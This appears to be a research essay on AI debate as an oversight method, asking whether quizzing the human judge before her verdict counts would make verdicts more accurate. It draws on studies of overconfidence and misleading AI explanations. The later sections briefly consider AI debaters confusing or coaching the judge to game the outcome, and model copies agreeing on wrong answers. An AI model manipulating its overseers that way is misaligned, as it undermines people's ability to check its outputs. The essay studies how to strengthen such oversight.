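To test this directly, researchers could ask each judge to say when she is ready to rule, record her verdict, and then have a random half of the judges hear two more rounds. If the judges who continued were right more often than those who stopped, the judges had said they were ready too soon. If those who continued switched from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right, the extra rounds would have taken time without improving accuracy.

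## Would testing the judge's understanding repair the criterion?

A judge who says she is ready to rule is reporting a feeling, and the experiments suggest that this feeling is a weak guide to whether she is right. A designer could instead require her to show her understanding by answering questions before her verdict counts. Walton added this kind of check for explainees in 2011. If it also worked for judges, his transfer condition might still help designers decide when to end a debate.

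### The feeling that ends an inquiry

In his warning about misleading confidence, Walton cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that a sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and that much of this sense comes from hindsight and overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment that Trout describes, people answered questions about common causes of death in the United States and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

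Hindsight matters less than overconfidence for a debate judge, since nobody tells her how the question turned out. Trout suggests that the settled feeling overconfidence produces may prompt "a stopping rule", because people who think they have found the causes of an event stop considering other explanations. A judge who can end the debate herself can act on that feeling.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related bias, the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, tried a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves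 again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain than before.

People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Bob's question about two-sided copies concerns a procedure, so Walton's main example may come from an area where people judge their own understanding fairly well. Asking why an O-ring failed is more like asking how a zip works, which is a question about a mechanism.

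The same gap appears in surveys. In *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, more than 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could pick out the correct definition and explanation, each from a list of three.

### After an explanation by an AI

Researchers who study AI explanations often measure how well people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that written explanations of charts about AI models raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26 points. The researchers also found that trust rose because perceived understanding did. An explanation that raised perceived understanding without improving actual understanding could therefore earn undeserved trust.

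In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) put people in a position much like a debate judge's. High-school graduates saw an AI's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of them too hard for the participants to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, judged whether each answer was right, and said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

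| Explanation | Rated helpful | Answer accepted, if helpful | Judgment right, if helpful | Judgment right, if not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 69.3% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 59.7% | 64.0% | 50.9% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 64.0% | 77.3% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Full text of the AI's reasoning | 56.5% | 86.7% | 55.8% | 66.7% |

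People who felt that the full reasoning had helped them accepted the answer 87% of the time, though only half the answers were right. People who found it unhelpful were more often correct, mainly because they rejected more answers. Arguments for and against did better, since people who found them helpful were right more often. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their evidence is thin, because overall accuracy was 60.4% with both sides and 53.8% with no explanation, and with about 200 judgments in each condition, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

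The clearest evidence about wrong explanations comes from videos made by people. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) showed each of 149 trainee teachers one of two videos about force, with the same visuals and speaker and each a little over two minutes long. One correctly taught that a force makes an object accelerate, while the other taught that a moving object stores force until it runs out. The researchers then scored the same multiple-choice test once for correct physics and once for answers that would be right if the misconception were true.

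| Measure | After the correct video | After the wrong video |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (1 is the most, 5 the least) | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| Score for correct physics (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Score for the misconception (0 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Felt understanding was almost the same in both groups, so it could not show which video a student had seen. Both test scores did distinguish the groups, because the researchers knew which answers were correct physics. If they had scored each student only on what that student's video taught, the two groups would have scored about the same (0.63 and 0.65).

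People sometimes judge their own understanding well. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 developers rated their understanding of code they had written themselves and code they had produced with an AI. The researchers measured comprehension by the time developers spent on each mutation, a small deliberate change to a program, and higher ratings went with less time. Programmers may judge themselves better because code they misunderstood often fails when they run it. Trout mentions an experiment in which persistent feedback eliminated overconfidence, but a debate judge gets no such feedback on a question whose answer nobody knows.

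### Examining the judge instead of the debaters

Walton (2006), in *Examination dialogue*, treats cross-examination in court as a leading example of that type of dialogue. AI debate already includes this kind of examination for the debaters. The judges in New York could question either debater, and the doubly-efficient protocol lets each debater question copies of the other. The judge, however, only has to say which side won.

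The experiments that came closest to examining the judge asked her about a different subtopic, or asked which side had used manipulation. Researchers asked those questions to study the judges, and a poor answer did not cancel a verdict.

Outside debate, explainers rarely test their listeners' understanding either. In *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, Alshomary, Lange and colleagues (2024) labelled 3,457 turns in Reddit explanation dialogues and found 17 that tested the explainee's understanding. That is about 0.5%, compared with 3.6% in dialogues with expert explainers. The Reddit tests appeared mostly in dialogues that went badly, perhaps because people check only when an explanation already seems to have failed.

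A formal system can make it harder for the listener to declare that she understands, without testing her understanding. In Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, the dialogue ends when the explainee says "understand", and she may say it only when she has no further queries or counterarguments. This rule would suit a well-informed listener, but a judge who knows almost nothing about a subject can run out of objections very quickly.

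Walton contrasts the feeling of understanding with an "epistemic sense" of the word, in which one person can fill gaps in another's reasoning. An examiner could therefore test the judge by removing a step from an argument and asking her to supply it. In the lighthouse debate, for instance, the judge should be able to say that A's revenge story works only if Ines knew who the captain was.

Asking the judge to apply an explanation to a new case may also correct the judge's confidence. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, compared physics students who only watched an explanatory video with others who also applied its content to new situations. Immediately afterwards, the second group's illusion of understanding was about 0.7 standard deviations smaller. Students who knew less beforehand were more prone to the illusion, which is a concern for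 debate because the judge is supposed to know less than the debaters.

### A closing rule

An examination could close a debate as follows:

1. The judge says that she is ready, gives her verdict and states how confident she is.
2. The debaters may not speak again.
3. An examiner draws questions at random from a pool the debaters have not seen. Their answers should follow from the real reasons for the right answer, without appearing in the transcript.
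4. The verdict counts if the judge reaches a set score. Otherwise it is void, or the debate resumes for another round and she later faces new questions.

The option to resume gives the judge a second chance, which Arioua and Croitoru's rule R6 denies an explainee. The debate still succeeds only if the verdict is right, so passing the test is a sign of success but does not guarantee it.

Suppose the test has eight yes-or-no questions and the pass mark is seven. A judge who guesses every answer has a 3.5% chance of passing. A judge with a 90% chance of getting each question right passes 81% of the time, and one with a 70% chance passes 26%. Three attempts would raise the guesser's chance to about 10%, so a designer who allows retakes needs a longer test or a higher pass mark.

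The choice of questions matters as much as their number. A judge who believes a false account will still answer correctly wherever that account and the true one agree. If the two accounts give different answers to at least two of the eight questions, a judge who consistently applies the false one will get at least two wrong and fail, but she can pass if they differ on only one.

The judge could probably keep the transcript beside her during the test. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people answered comprehension questions about original or AI-simplified texts, and the results held whether or not they could look back at the text. There is even less reason to stop a debate judge from looking back if the answers are not in the transcript.

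### What the test would change

Let r be the share of judges with right verdicts who pass the test, and w the share of judges with wrong verdicts who pass. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a judge's verdict is right by r/w. The table, whose numbers are all invented, starts with 1,000 verdicts, 700 of them right.

| r | w | Right verdicts that count | Wrong verdicts that count | Share usable | Accuracy |
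|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | No test | 700 | 300 | 100% | 70.0% |
| 60% | 20% | 420 | 60 | 48.0% | 87.5% |
| 30% | 5% | 210 | 15 | 22.5% | 93.3% |
| 60% | 50% | 420 | 150 | 57.0% | 73.7% |
| 60% | 75% | 420 | 225 | 64.5% | 65.1% |

When 60% of right judges and 20% of wrong ones pass, the test removes four-fifths of the wrong verdicts but also discards 280 right ones. The stricter test in the next row reaches 93% accuracy but leaves more than three-quarters of the questions undecided. In the last row, wrong judges pass more often than right ones, so the test lowers accuracy. This could happen if the false account were simpler than the true one and the examiner asked only whether the judge had followed the winner's argument.

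A test cannot make verdicts reliable when the debate misleads most of its judges. Only 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts on *The Missing Briefcase* were right. Starting from that accuracy, even the test with rates of 60% and 20% raises it to only about 55%.

A designer should also compare the test with a simpler safeguard, a second judge. Suppose each judge is right with probability a, their errors are independent, and a verdict counts only if both agree. The second judge agrees with a right verdict with probability a and with a wrong one with probability 1 − a, so her agreement multiplies the odds that the verdict is right by a/(1 − a). For a = 0.7, that is about 2.3. The judges agree in 58% of cases, and 84.5% of the verdicts they agree on are right. The test produces more accurate verdicts than a second judge only if r/w is greater than a/(1 − a). However, the judges' errors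 may well not be independent, because a misleading debate could lead both to the same mistake.

### Who writes the answer key?

The most serious objection is that the examiner must know the answers. An experimenter who has read the hidden story can ask about a later scene that makes sense only if Ines wanted revenge. In real oversight, nobody has a hidden story to check against. The examiner can still write questions from the transcript, such as whether the revenge account still holds if the letter stayed sealed, but these test whether the judge has followed the account, not whether it is true.

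The physics videos give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the students' scores in each group followed a bell curve and the pass mark was 0.6. If they were scored on correct physics, about 57% of those who saw the correct video would pass, and 30% of those who saw the wrong one. If judges passed at those rates, the test would raise accuracy from 70% to about 82%, slightly less than adding an independent second judge would. If students were instead scored on the account they had heard, 57% of the first group and 62% of the second would pass, and accuracy would fall from 70% to about 68%. Debate judges hear both sides, so they may not behave like students who saw one video. But the calculation shows that a judge can pass a test based on a false account by understanding that account well.

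*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) offers more support for tests whose correct answers are known. Participants learned to predict an AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Only the group with fully correct explanations predicted the decisions better than chance. A judge with a partly wrong account might likewise fail questions about what really happened. But the experimenters could score the predictions only because they had the AI's actual decisions.

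One reply is that the debaters could supply the answer key. Before the verdict, each could answer the proposed questions separately, and the examiner would keep only the questions they agreed on. Neither would yet know which answers would help it, and they would probably agree on many conditional questions, including the one about the sealed letter. The judge would then have to show that she understood both sides, which treating her as an explainee did not ensure by itself. The test might reveal that she had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. It could do little if the honest debater had left out important evidence, which was an even more common problem among the wrong verdicts in New York. Two copies of one AI model may also agree on a wrong answer.

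A weaker check needs no answer key. Rozenblit and Keil's participants became less sure of themselves after trying to explain, so the examiner could ask the judge to write out why the winner is right and then ask whether she still wants to rule. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), people who gave more explanations also scored higher on a test of 14 statements, though the correlation was weak (τ = 0.16). They may have learned from explaining, or they may have explained more because they already understood more. Either way, a judge who can fluently write out a false account may become even surer of it.

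Designers could also measure r and w for a transcript-based test on questions with known answers, and use the test on other questions only if right judges passed it much more often than wrong ones. This would help if the new debates resembled those used for the measurements. An AI examiner would need to be tested the same way. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations AI judges rated highly gave human learners no advantage over learning by themselves, so an AI's judgment of how clear an explanation is may be a poor guide to what a person has learned from it.

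### Coaching, confusion and cost

If debaters know that a test is coming, they may coach the judge. Some coaching would be welcome, since a debater who teaches her what would follow from a sealed letter is explaining the argument. Coaching would be less welcome if the debater drilled her in likely answers without giving reasons, which would also use up words it needed for evidence. Drawing questions after the debate makes drilling harder, but a debater could still learn what the questions are usually like over thousands of training debates.

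A debater who is losing may prefer to confuse the judge. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and a void verdict scores 0.5 for each side. A debater with a 30% chance of winning does better if the judge fails the test and the verdict is void, so it has a reason to make the whole debate hard to follow. If a void verdict scored 0 for both sides, that debater would gain nothing by confusing the judge, and the side that expected to win would have a reason to make sure she understood. But the game would no longer be zero-sum, as Irving and colleagues assume in their case for debate.

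The test also takes time. If a debate takes one unit of time and the test adds a quarter of a unit, each usable verdict in the row with pass rates of 60% and 20% takes 1.25/0.48, or about 2.6 units. Two judges, each with a separate debate, would take 2/0.58, or about 3.4 units per usable verdict. In both cases, someone still has to deal with the undecided questions, which are probably harder than average.

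Defenders of the third view would add that some of the discarded verdicts are good. The verifier who shuffled two graphs could not explain why they differed, so any test of her reasons would discard a nearly certain result. People can also benefit from advice they have barely read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87% of the participants who saw an attention check hidden in an AI's explanation missed it, yet accuracy across the whole experiment rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterwards. The check appeared only where the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, so people may have read more carefully when the AI disagreed.

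This objection is strongest where a theorem or a reliable track record already supports the procedure. In those cases, the examiner can limit the test to the judge's understanding of the question she has to decide. If she has to check one clause of a contract, the examiner could first ask her what several similar clauses mean, including some with double negatives. That would test for the mistake most likely to mislead her, and the examiner could know the answers in advance.

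### An experiment with four groups

No experiment so far has made a debate verdict depend on a test of this kind. Researchers could try it by randomly assigning judges to four groups and using hidden stories whose answers the researchers know.

| | The verdict counts only after a pass | Surprise questions after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The judge ends the debate | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| The length is fixed | Group 3 | Group 4 |

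Groups 1 and 3 would know about the test in advance and earn a bonus only for a correct verdict that the test did not remove. Groups 2 and 4 would answer the same questions without warning, after earning any bonus, so the researchers could work out which of their verdicts the test would have removed. If groups 1 and 3 were more accurate even before the researchers discarded any verdicts, expecting a test would have made judges listen better. If they were more accurate only afterwards, the test would be acting as a filter.

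The fixed length for each judge in group 4 should be the number of rounds heard by a randomly chosen judge in group 2, and group 3's lengths should be set from group 1's in the same way. Both kinds of debate would then have the same average length, so the comparison would show whether judges choose good moments to stop.

People who have read the stories but not the debates should write one set of questions, and people who have read only the debates should write another. Every judge would answer both. If judges who ruled correctly passed the second set much more often than those who ruled incorrectly, the test would be usable in oversight, where only the second set is available. If the difference appeared only on the first set, the test would be useful mainly to experimenters. If it appeared on neither, understanding the arguments would have little to do with ruling correctly, and there would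 be no reason to prolong a debate until the judge understood them. The researchers should also ask each judge, before and after the questions, how well she thinks she has understood, to learn whether the test provides any information beyond her own assessment.

The researchers would need about 290 independent verdicts in each group, or nearly 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%. In some further debates, they could instruct the honest debater to leave out the decisive passage. They could then estimate how many errors a transcript-based test cannot catch by counting the judges who ruled for the wrong side and still passed it.
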